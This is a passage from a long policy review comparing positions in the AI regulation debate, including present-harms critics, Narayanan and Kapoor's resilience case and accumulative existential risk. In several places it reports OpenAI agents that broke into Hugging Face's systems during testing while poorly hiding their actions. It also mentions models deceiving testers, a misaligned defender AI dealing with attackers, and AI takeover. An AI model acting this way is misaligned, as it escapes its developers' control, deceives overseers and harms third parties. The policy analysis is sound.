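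AI Now makes a more political version of the argument. In 2023 the US Senate held nine "insight forums" on AI, mostly behind closed doors. AI Now's directors, Kak and Myers West, called them a stalling tactic that turned momentum for regulation into an industry-dominated discussion. Myers West also distrusts the audits that many proposals rely on, because under-resourced outsiders would have to police some of the world's richest companies.

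On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later, Gebru told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that industry leaders were lobbying for "self-policing" to avoid liability under existing laws.

### Licences and incumbents

Gebru calls this regulatory capture, and critics apply the term to licensing in particular. Large developers can absorb the fixed cost of approval more easily than start-ups. The licensing agency will also need experts, most of whom work for the companies it supervises. El Louadi adds that if dominant firms come to look like the only credible guardians of safety, governments may hesitate to enforce competition and privacy law against them.

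People with quite different politics use the same argument. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), published by the conservative outlet Townhall, predicts that new federal rules would create an oligopoly and crush open-source models. It quotes Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, who thinks existing law on cyberattacks is probably sufficient if authorities enforce it and adapt it to AI. Delangue's view carries weight because his company was the victim of the attack. But the company also depends on developers sharing models freely, so he too has a commercial interest.

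The incumbency argument is a good reason to worry about licences that every developer would need. It has much less force against a law like SB 53, which reserves its heavier duties for large companies. It also doesn't favour sector rules, because those have fixed costs too: a yearly bias audit is more costly for a start-up selling recruitment software, relative to its size, than for an established competitor. Townhall takes the argument to its natural conclusion and opposes nearly all new AI regulation, which is far from what AI Now or Gebru wants.

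### Is doom good advertising?

Critics also question the motives of those who give the warnings. Investors and customers who believe that a product might end civilisation will also believe that it can do routine work, such as writing a sales report. An essay in Undark says that "doomsaying is great marketing." Any business or government that hears how powerful AI is will fear being left behind. According to Horgan's summary in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* treats talk of doom as an especially clever kind of hype, because it also casts the people who build AI as the heroes who must save everyone from it.

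The companies' behaviour gives the suspicion some support. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked why the industry leaders who signed the May 2023 statement on extinction didn't shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments if they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. In September 2026, one Anthropic employee gave an explanation that is at least coherent. According to Common Dreams in *'This Is an Emergency'*, the employee said developers carry on partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals.

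But many of the people who warn of loss of control have no AI products to sell. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) reports that more than 100 professors of AI signed the 2023 statement. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google that year so that he could speak more freely. In September 2026 the legislators behind three state frontier laws called recent incidents "a warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Company staff do have a financial stake, but their warnings often go against it. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* reports that more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for a way to slow development down, which would be unlikely to raise the value of any shares they hold.

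Companies have also fought frontier rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political campaign group, with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's frontier law. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, accuses "Big Tech" and its allies in the administration of trying to stop states from regulating AI at all.

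Critics have replies to some of this. The DAIR statement describes academics in the field as largely dependent on Silicon Valley for money, and Reuters noted in 2023 that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. More importantly, a company can benefit from vague talk about its product's power and still oppose any bill that would restrain it. Gebru's charge that executives talk up superintelligence while lobbying for self-regulation predicts this combination. The lobbying is therefore compatible with the claim that talk of doom serves the companies, but it badly undermines the further claim that they secretly want frontier regulation.

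A bad motive doesn't make a warning false. Price and Connelly advise decision-makers to disregard attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm, unless the motive affects their credibility. A developer's unsupported claims about how dangerous its new model is deserve some skepticism, because they can also serve as advertising. That concern doesn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face, since the victim had no reason to advertise OpenAI's products.

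The advertising argument is a complaint about policy only if the advertising also affects its audience. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found little sign of such an effect in survey experiments.

### After the incidents of 2026

Much of the 2023 criticism assumed that language models could do little. Bender and Hanna compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions, and denied that they could reason. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* objects that left-wing magazines had come to treat this view as beyond question by early 2026, when it was already out of date. Developers now train models to work through problems in steps, and even just predicting the next word may require a model to represent much about the world.

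The Hugging Face attack makes it even harder to maintain the old view that AI is feeble. The agents may have understood nothing, in Bender's sense, but they still broke into a company's systems. Critics who had relied on that view needed a new argument, but the attack did not weaken arguments based on what happened to Williams or the tutors.

Gebru and Bender have largely kept to their position. Gebru still speaks of "faulty, unreliable systems", and in 2026 she received a Right Livelihood Award for her work on AI's harms and hype. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Bender complains that news coverage treats industry insiders with awe as the experts and brings in critics as sceptics. AI Now has also stayed with its usual subjects. In 2025 Kak testified against a ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws, and in June 2026 Myers West warned a Senate committee about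 the risks the industry poses to the economy and the public. The institute has since joined the public-sector union AFSCME and other groups in a letter, published by Check My Ads, that asks Congress to set a minimum standard that states can exceed.

Others accept part of the case for frontier rules. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that talk of extinction by 2030 is absurd and has made AI's present harms worse. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he accepts that some of what Jacob Coxon says is true, and defends him against personal attacks. Coxon is the Anthropic researcher whose resignation started the September alarm. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor who has written on AI in employment, told the Harvard Gazette in *Where better than universities?* (2026) that liability matters even more now that AI agents "can run amok". Much like supporters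 of frontier regulation, she thinks American law relies too much on lawsuits after something terrible has happened, and she wants rules in place beforehand.

The clearest shift has been among consumer advocates and politicians on the left. After Coxon's resignation, JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen cited the insiders' warnings as a reason for Congress to act, and complained that no agency could investigate serious AI incidents. Representative Greg Casar, a leading House progressive, called the situation an emergency and demanded a ban on superintelligence. His ally Bernie Sanders had already been sounding the alarm for some time. Senator Ed Markey's *AI Accountability Agenda* keeps to the older list of issues: workers, children, civil rights, health care and data centres.

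Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, go furthest towards combining the two approaches. They concede that laws for a few frontier companies "may be necessary today", but say these laws will not address the problems that Congress never dealt with in search, social media, cloud computing and the trade in personal data. AI companies now train their models on that data and reach their customers through those markets. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new federal agency to enforce safety testing and transparency, promote competition, and protect people's data from surveillance and theft.

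## The case for resilience and rules on use instead of control over models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI could help someone carry out a damaging cyberattack or make a biological weapon. But they think governments should put most of their defences outside the AI model, in the power grids, hospitals and DNA suppliers that an attacker would have to get past. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

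They call their strategy resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They reject nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain dangerous AI capabilities. Its tools include export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or modify them.

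### A transformative technology that spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, in the same class as electricity and the internet. The word has caused some confusion, and their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains that it does not mean mundane or predictable.

Their main claim is that AI will change society slowly, because a new method has little effect until companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around it. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. If most of AI's benefits and risks also arrive when people use it, regulators can deal with each use as it appears. The 2025 essay therefore favours regulating use over development, with exceptions such as transparency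 duties for developers.

One of its examples is a sepsis prediction tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals. The tool did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew, and no test of a frontier model would have found that mistake.

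Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of broad sector rules too. A law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" treats software that decides claims the same as software that reads scanned forms.

The case for resilience and rules on use does not require AI progress to stall. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organisation called STABL with Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the California report on frontier policy. The three want to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced, although AI has improved rapidly at tasks with easily checked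 answers. They plan to repeat the tests with better models, which may produce different results. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, which is why they call resilience the most neglected defence.

### What makes an intervention extraordinary

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson praised *AI as Normal Technology* but asked what would follow if it was wrong. He thought AI's dangers might force governments to stop companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied with another Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which describes three features that make a government intervention "extraordinary".

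The more of these three features a government intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. The first is precaution, which means restricting people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, especially when a less restrictive remedy exists. The second is a burden on people who don't cause the harm. For example, a ban on releasing a model restricts its developer and everyone with a good use for it because a criminal might misuse it. The third is bypassing the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

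SB 53 is fairly mild by this test. It is precautionary and falls on developers, but legislators passed it in the usual way and it mostly requires documents. The export controls that the Trump administration used against two Anthropic models in June 2026 arguably had all three features. Hashim, in *Government control of AI has begun*, is also concerned about process, objecting to the White House deciding unilaterally who gets access to dangerous capabilities and wanting Congress to act.

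But ordinary regulation is often precautionary and often burdens blameless companies. Drug makers must test their products before sale even if they have never hurt anyone. The 2025 essay itself cites official supervision of medical devices as one reason medicine adopts AI cautiously. The complaint about burdening the wrong people also doesn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out.

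### A single chokepoint

Nonproliferation has worked reasonably well for nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Even then, it has required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such physical bottleneck in AI. They argue that the main techniques are common knowledge, that rival states can match the best models within months, and that open-weight models are also only a few months behind. They consider US export controls on chips a modest measure that can't stop a dangerous capability from spreading for long.

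If a society relies only on control over AI models, its defenders would be unprepared if someone leaked a model's parameters or a breakthrough made training much cheaper. Restricting the number of models also gives attackers a common target. Worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could likewise expose every product built on it.

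Narayanan and Kapoor predict that governments committed to nonproliferation will have to keep tightening controls. Chip controls don't stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model, so a government would have to restrict those models, and then paid access to closed ones too. That would require licences, with officials continually deciding which models companies may release. They ask supporters of nonproliferation where they would stop, and whether they would also restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries.

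Proponents draw some of their evidence from earlier US attempts to restrict information and software. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some.

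In June 2026, the Trump administration moved from voluntary review to export controls within ten days, which partly supports the prediction of escalation. But escalation is not inevitable. Congress narrowed the bomb-making bill before passing it, courts and officials rolled back the encryption controls, and California followed SB 1047 with the lighter SB 53.

### What resilience would consist of

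Internet worms once caused billions of dollars in damage. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing fixes. Nobody restricted access to computers to stop the worms. Defenders also adopted fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

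The May 2026 essay acknowledges that this transition was painful, with 15-year-olds taking down leading shopping sites and search engines. To make the next one less painful, it proposes that friendly testers use AI to attack schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, so that these institutions can fix their weaknesses before real attackers exploit them. It also proposes extending rewards for reporting flaws beyond tech companies' products. This work is growing because operators are building AI into the same systems. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that the adoption of AI in US critical infrastructure is moving faster than the ability to guard against its risks.

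The comparison with fuzzers is already dated, because a fuzzer only finds flaws, whereas OpenAI's agents went on to break into a company. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor say it is plausible that such agents will give attackers the advantage, and they call for urgent help for defenders.

Their biosecurity programme starts from the fact that a bioterrorist needs more than information. An attacker must also get materials and specialised equipment, and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track access to dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures would work just as well against someone who had never used AI.

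However, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) warns in *Regulating AI Development* that AI could design new genetic sequences that existing screening databases would not recognise.

The 2025 essay's resilience measures also include early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government, whistleblower protection and duties to report harmful incidents. The essay argues that these would help however AI develops. It is more cautious about open-weight releases, wide access to AI for defence, and competition among regulators, because these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It still favours pursuing them for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than expected. But governments can't easily reverse the release of an open-weight model.

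A reviewer in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, takes the essay to mean that new AI safety laws would be premature. That reading is too broad, because incident reporting and whistleblower protection would probably need new laws.

### Why governments have neglected it

Narayanan and Kapoor blame the neglect of resilience on the US government's difficulty with ordinary policymaking. To protect hospitals and power grids, Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate and many local bodies have to act. A president can restrict a few AI companies without any of that. Putting the burden on the companies that create the risk is also morally satisfying.

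This explanation counts against their own proposal, because if the US government is so bad at coordinating agencies and spending money on prevention, it may deliver much less resilience than they plan. A fair comparison would assume that both restrictions and resilience measures will be flawed in practice. They know that reforming government will be hard, but think it worthwhile because later technologies will raise the same problems.

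Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but this leaves taxpayers and hospitals to pay for protection against products that others profit from. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives countries a self-interested reason to pay. He expects AI accidents to keep happening and thinks a country that handles them well could gain more from AI than one that merely develops the best systems first. RAND, where Jackson works, has also published a proposal to make resilience the central goal of AI policy (RAND, 2026).

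### The market-minded case

Some people reach a similar conclusion mainly because they worry about innovation and American competitiveness. Koonin, a former chief scientist of BP now at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, thinks rules for AI in hiring, lending and medicine are feasible and does not contest them. But he objects to attempts to control the development of better models worldwide.

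One of his reasons is that inspectors could not verify compliance, because training a model on rented computers looks the same from outside as forecasting the weather. Another is that countries tend to abandon agreements that put them at a disadvantage. He cites climate treaties, and thinks the temptation would be stronger with AI because of its military value. Even if governments did agree, doctors, farmers and others who benefit from AI would press them to drop the limits.

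These are good reasons to doubt a global treaty. They are weaker objections to a domestic law covering a handful of known companies, and Koonin wants such a law. It would require developers operating in the United States to keep records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents. A government body could inspect these records in confidence and require fixes. Koonin opposes requiring approval before release, but his proposal is close to the reporting regime that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

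Koonin and the Princeton authors disagree about who should have the best models. He wants the United States to keep its lead, while they worry about a few companies controlling the technology. The US lead can itself look dangerous from India. In June, Washington told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models. The Indian Express' *On AI, the US and China have an outdated arms race mindset* concludes that India should favour open-weight models, because no single government can switch them off.

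Other market-minded writers are more sceptical of new rules. Bronwyn Howell, interviewed in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating AI*, contrasts AI with medicines. Tests give a drug maker a good idea of the safe dose before sale, but nobody knows everything an AI model can do. Howell argues that precautionary rules might therefore block AI's benefits without anyone knowing what harm they were meant to prevent. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, supports a federal framework only if it overrides state law, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

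A call to regulate use instead of models can therefore mean very different things. Some people want little more than enforcement of existing laws. Narayanan and Kapoor want more than that, and they call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, worse working conditions and growing inequality matter far more than catastrophic risks. Their position is close to that of critics who want to put present harms first.

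### If AI is not normal

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson accepts much of the economic argument, noting that unemployment was still below 5% more than three years after ChatGPT's release. He is less sure that the past is a guide to a technology that might improve itself, because cars changed the world but could not transform themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had put the chance of AI being able to improve itself by 2028 at 60%.

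According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, Thompson also argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its abilities surprise even its developers. He thinks dangers could therefore appear quickly in many fields, which would justify extraordinary measures. Howell agrees that AI's abilities are hard to predict but concludes that this is a reason against such measures.

The choice between resilience and control depends not only on how little is known about future harms, but also on whether people could recover from them and how long they would need to prepare. Resilience offers some protection against surprises because data backups and emergency services are useful in almost any disaster, but some defences, such as DNA screening, work only against a danger that somebody has foreseen. In September Narayanan and Kapoor advised governments to identify specific risks and build defences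 against each, which leaves Thompson's objection largely unanswered.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their assumptions more directly. The group expects AI to begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years. It also argues that AI does not spread slowly, because individuals adopt it without waiting for their institutions, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Individual adoption is also a problem for rules on use, because a regulator may not know about a medical tool that no hospital has bought.

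The two groups also disagree about which risks are too uncertain to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk because research might show that the true risk is zero. Astronomers faced a similar uncertainty in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth and then settled the question with further measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think observation could settle the risk of nuclear war in the same way.

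AI Futures Project answers that estimates of the risk of nuclear war are also uncertain. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. AI Futures Project adds that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that. This complaint about consistency is fair. Governments need a better reason to set aside the risk of an AI takeover than the difficulty of estimating it, although the complaint doesn't make a takeover likely.

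Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on a model does this, while spending on hospital security does not. AI Futures Project asks whether rules against biased AI would pass the same test.

### When the AI itself is the attacker

The 2025 essay argues that defences against misuse would also protect people from misaligned AI, because a well-secured network is hard for either a human or an AI to break into. AI Futures Project replies that defenders will rely on AI too. If their AI is also misaligned, it might fail to defend them, or even make a deal with the attacker. This risk is similar to that of an intelligence agency that encrypts its messages but still has to worry that its employees are spies.

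Rules on use would not have applied to the 2026 incidents, because OpenAI's agents misbehaved during testing. In their September essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish alignment, which concerns a model's aims, from control, which means security measures that stop an agent from doing damage whatever its aims. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They expect extra spending on control to do more good than extra spending on alignment, although nobody has solved control for more capable agents.

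They also admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

Better security at Hugging Face might have limited the damage, but only OpenAI could have confined its agents. Narayanan and Kapoor now want liability for companies over what their agents do, and standards for how AI companies govern themselves. Both measures would put duties on developers, and the standards would resemble the entity-based rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour.

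They are somewhat reassured that the agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. But agents that hid their actions well would not have made the news, so the known incidents are poor evidence that there were no others.

### Using restrictions to buy time

Restrictions and resilience can work together. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limits on access might help in the short run, and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, builds a strategy around time to prepare in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She wants societies to use "adaptation buffers", which The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* defines as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability.

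Some supporters of frontier rules also favor resilience. Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) with Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues. The paper argues that limits on models become less feasible as more developers appear, and that societies should complement these limits by reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

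The US government and large technology companies faced this kind of deadline in December 2026, when they urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers after advances in cryptography and hacking. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, thinks some of AI's new capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. If he is right, that lead gives everyone else some time to replace their encryption, but it does not remove the need to replace it.

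A lasting ban on open-weight models would be much harder to reconcile with resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor think such models spread power and give defenders useful tools, but concede that a superintelligence nobody can control could also be released this way. They call this tension inescapable, while AI Futures Project thinks they exaggerate it. The group does not want to ban open models while leaving companies alone, and says that most attempts at AI safety regulation have tried to protect open-source projects. It expects companies' own models to become dangerous well before open ones do, so rules could start with the companies. But if open models are only a few months behind, governments would soon have to decide what to do about them too.

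## The case that the two aims support each other

Everyday harms from AI may make catastrophes worse by weakening a society's ability to absorb shocks. For example, a country whose citizens trust neither the government nor the news would cope badly with a large cyberattack. Some researchers therefore support preventing both disasters and the harms that AI already does, and expect progress on one to help with the other.

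### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. In the decisive kind, a superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe in one overwhelming event. Her example is a well-known thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It seizes computers and factories to make more paperclips, and each gain makes it more capable of seizing others, until nobody can stop it.

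In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms weaken institutions over time, until a shock comes that society can no longer absorb. No single AI system has to be especially powerful. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where individually trivial greenhouse gas emissions add up to a significant total.

She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Both democracies and autocracies use AI to watch their citizens, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth.

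Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already destabilised, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided and distrustful for governments to restore order easily. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes because conditions have changed so much. Every government is busy with its own crisis, so nobody coordinates an international response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Civilisation may not survive the combination of these problems, even if it might have survived any one of them.

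The attack that serves as the trigger in this story blacks out three continents. That would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, and preventing it would still be very important. The accumulated harms mainly explain why the world fails to recover.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered from the pandemic, which weakens the example.

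Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that her scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out the people who would organise against the decline. This is nearly right, though she does mention citizens resisting surveillance, which only leads governments to watch them more closely. Jedlička thinks public opposition could slow or reverse the decline. But he also thinks that merely expecting very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives, so the future he describes is less predictable than hers but not much safer.

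In other accounts, catastrophe can come without a sudden shock. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, as Jedlička summarises it, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI outperforms them, until institutions no longer serve human interests. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version, in which AI takes over so much work that people can't afford basic necessities. Because the hazard is AI being good at many tasks, which is also what most people want from it, much of the protection in the paper's analysis comes later, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. On this view, even someone who cares only about existential risk has a reason to support labour and welfare policy.

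The argument doesn't extend to every present harm, and Kasirzadeh says that some social risks have no existential implications. Software that rejected 200 older tutors seems unlikely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation, so a law against it would need a different justification, such as fairness to the applicants.

Slow harms are also hard to measure. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea of accumulative harm to ordinary conversations with chatbots, whose influence may build up through repetition. It argues that gradual harms are no less significant for being harder to notice and to trace to a cause, though that difficulty doesn't make them more significant.

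### Present AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the more modest claim that today's AI and its near-term successors could be a "risk factor", a term they borrow from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens the response to one, without necessarily being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might push governments to use nuclear or biological weapons.

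They argue that AI already contributes to several such factors. Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, and material that provokes anger holds attention. This helps falsehoods spread, including ones about vaccines, so the next pandemic could kill more people. It also makes it harder for the public to agree on what to do about climate change. An AI arms race between states could raise the chance of nuclear war. Such a race also gives developers a reason to skimp on safety, which makes a future loss of control more likely. Surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which Ord would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

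Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen made this argument before ChatGPT appeared, and it does not depend on a forecast of how capable AI will become. Its weakness is that nobody knows how large the effects are. In their diagram of the connections, tension between states affects five of their six sources of existential risk, while surveillance of citizens affects only one. They call any ranking based on the diagram speculative, because it contains no probabilities.

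Even a rough version of that ranking would be inconvenient for people who want sector rules first. Rules on hiring and lending would do almost nothing about rivalry between the United States and China. Rules on social media or police surveillance could more plausibly reduce existential risk.

### Are there really two camps?

Bristow and colleagues argue that the idea of two camps to be reconciled is a stereotype. Their paper is an essay on published arguments, not a survey. It lists questions that divide people in other ways, such as whether AI will soon be able to do most paid work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and whether open models are dangerous. Libertarians, security professionals and open-source developers don't fit neatly into either camp, and some people on both the political left and right take uncontrollable AI seriously. Samuel Hammond, for example, wants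 safety tests for frontier laboratories and deregulation almost everywhere else, which fits neither stereotype.

The essay shows that such people exist, but not how common they are. Bristow and colleagues knew of no comprehensive map of opinion. They worry that if people keep describing the debate as a fight between two sides, it will become one.

Research on AI does look fairly divided. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two. Yet 51% of authors with at least two papers counted as "mixed". (The test for this was generous. The study classified papers by keywords, so a safety paper that used a single ethics term could make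 its author mixed.)

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used an AI model to classify 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers by how they treated the other field, and checked a sample themselves. About 95% did not engage with it substantially. Only 59 papers seriously tried to combine the two fields, while 32 mainly attacked the other one. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack. Most of the lack of engagement is probably due to specialisation, since someone studying a technical fault in a model has little reason to discuss racial bias in policing.

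In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years. The five risks they expected to be most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. This mixture doesn't match the stereotype of either side in the dispute. But the list is an average, so two groups with opposite priorities could have produced it even if no individual expert held such a mixture of views.

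This evidence suggests that there are two research communities that rarely work together, but that opinions vary much more widely than a two-way split would imply. That variety leaves room for agreement on policy.

### Measures both sides could use

In July 2025, people with very different expectations about AI met at a workshop run by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Narayanan and Kapoor then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes AI rapidly becoming superintelligent. In the essay, they agree that the law should require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures. They also support independent audits of models during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal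 protection for outside researchers, and more technical experts in government. The essay doesn't mention liability or licensing.

Narayanan and Kapoor are not typical of the critics who put present harms first, but those critics could use most of these measures too. A regulator that received reports of rogue agents, such as those that hijacked the German website, could also collect reports of wrongful arrests or faulty hospital software. It could then notice when one product keeps failing in different places. The regulator could do this only if the law defined an incident more broadly than SB 53 does.

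Whistleblowers are useful to both sides because staff often learn of a problem first. An employee might know that a model deceived its testers, or that a medical tool works badly for women. Bristow and colleagues say that some researchers suffered professionally for speaking up about present harms, often at companies that now profess concern about loss of control.

Both sides also need auditors who are independent of the company and have enough access to a system to test it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that people who disagree about near-term and long-term risks can still agree to pay for better ways of measuring those risks.

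Liability helps people like Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, get compensation. It also gives developers a financial reason to keep their AI agents confined, though people who mainly fear extinction gain least from it.

Both sides also worry about concentrated power. Critics of the AI industry object to the control that a few companies have over workers and data, while people who fear a takeover don't want one company or its AI to have so much power. This shared concern helped to produce an unusual alliance in March 2026. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute announced a declaration from faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions, progressive groups and prominent people in AI. According to *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (Dawn, 2026), supporters included Steve Bannon,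 and the themes of the declaration's 34 principles include human control, concentration of power and corporate accountability. The preamble of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) puts national security alongside jobs, privacy and childhood.

The agreement extends to some legislation, although supporting a bill that spends money or restricts someone is harder than signing a list of principles. AI Now and the Future of Life Institute had different priorities in 2023, but both have opposed attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

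Limiting concentrated power could also increase another risk, competition between AI developers. The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted put both risks among the five most severe. Breaking up a dominant AI company would reduce the concentration of power, but it might create several rivals that each have a reason to rush.

### Choices that remain

Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Doing both would require more staff than either approach alone. A government that can afford ten more inspectors couldn't use her theory to decide how to divide them between the two, because she leaves open how to measure accumulating harm and how to tell when it is becoming dangerous.

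The answer depends heavily on timing. Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040. When the joint essay appeared in November 2025, three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything as well as top human experts. Someone with those expectations could accept everything Kasirzadeh says about accumulative risk and still send all ten inspectors to the frontier laboratories.

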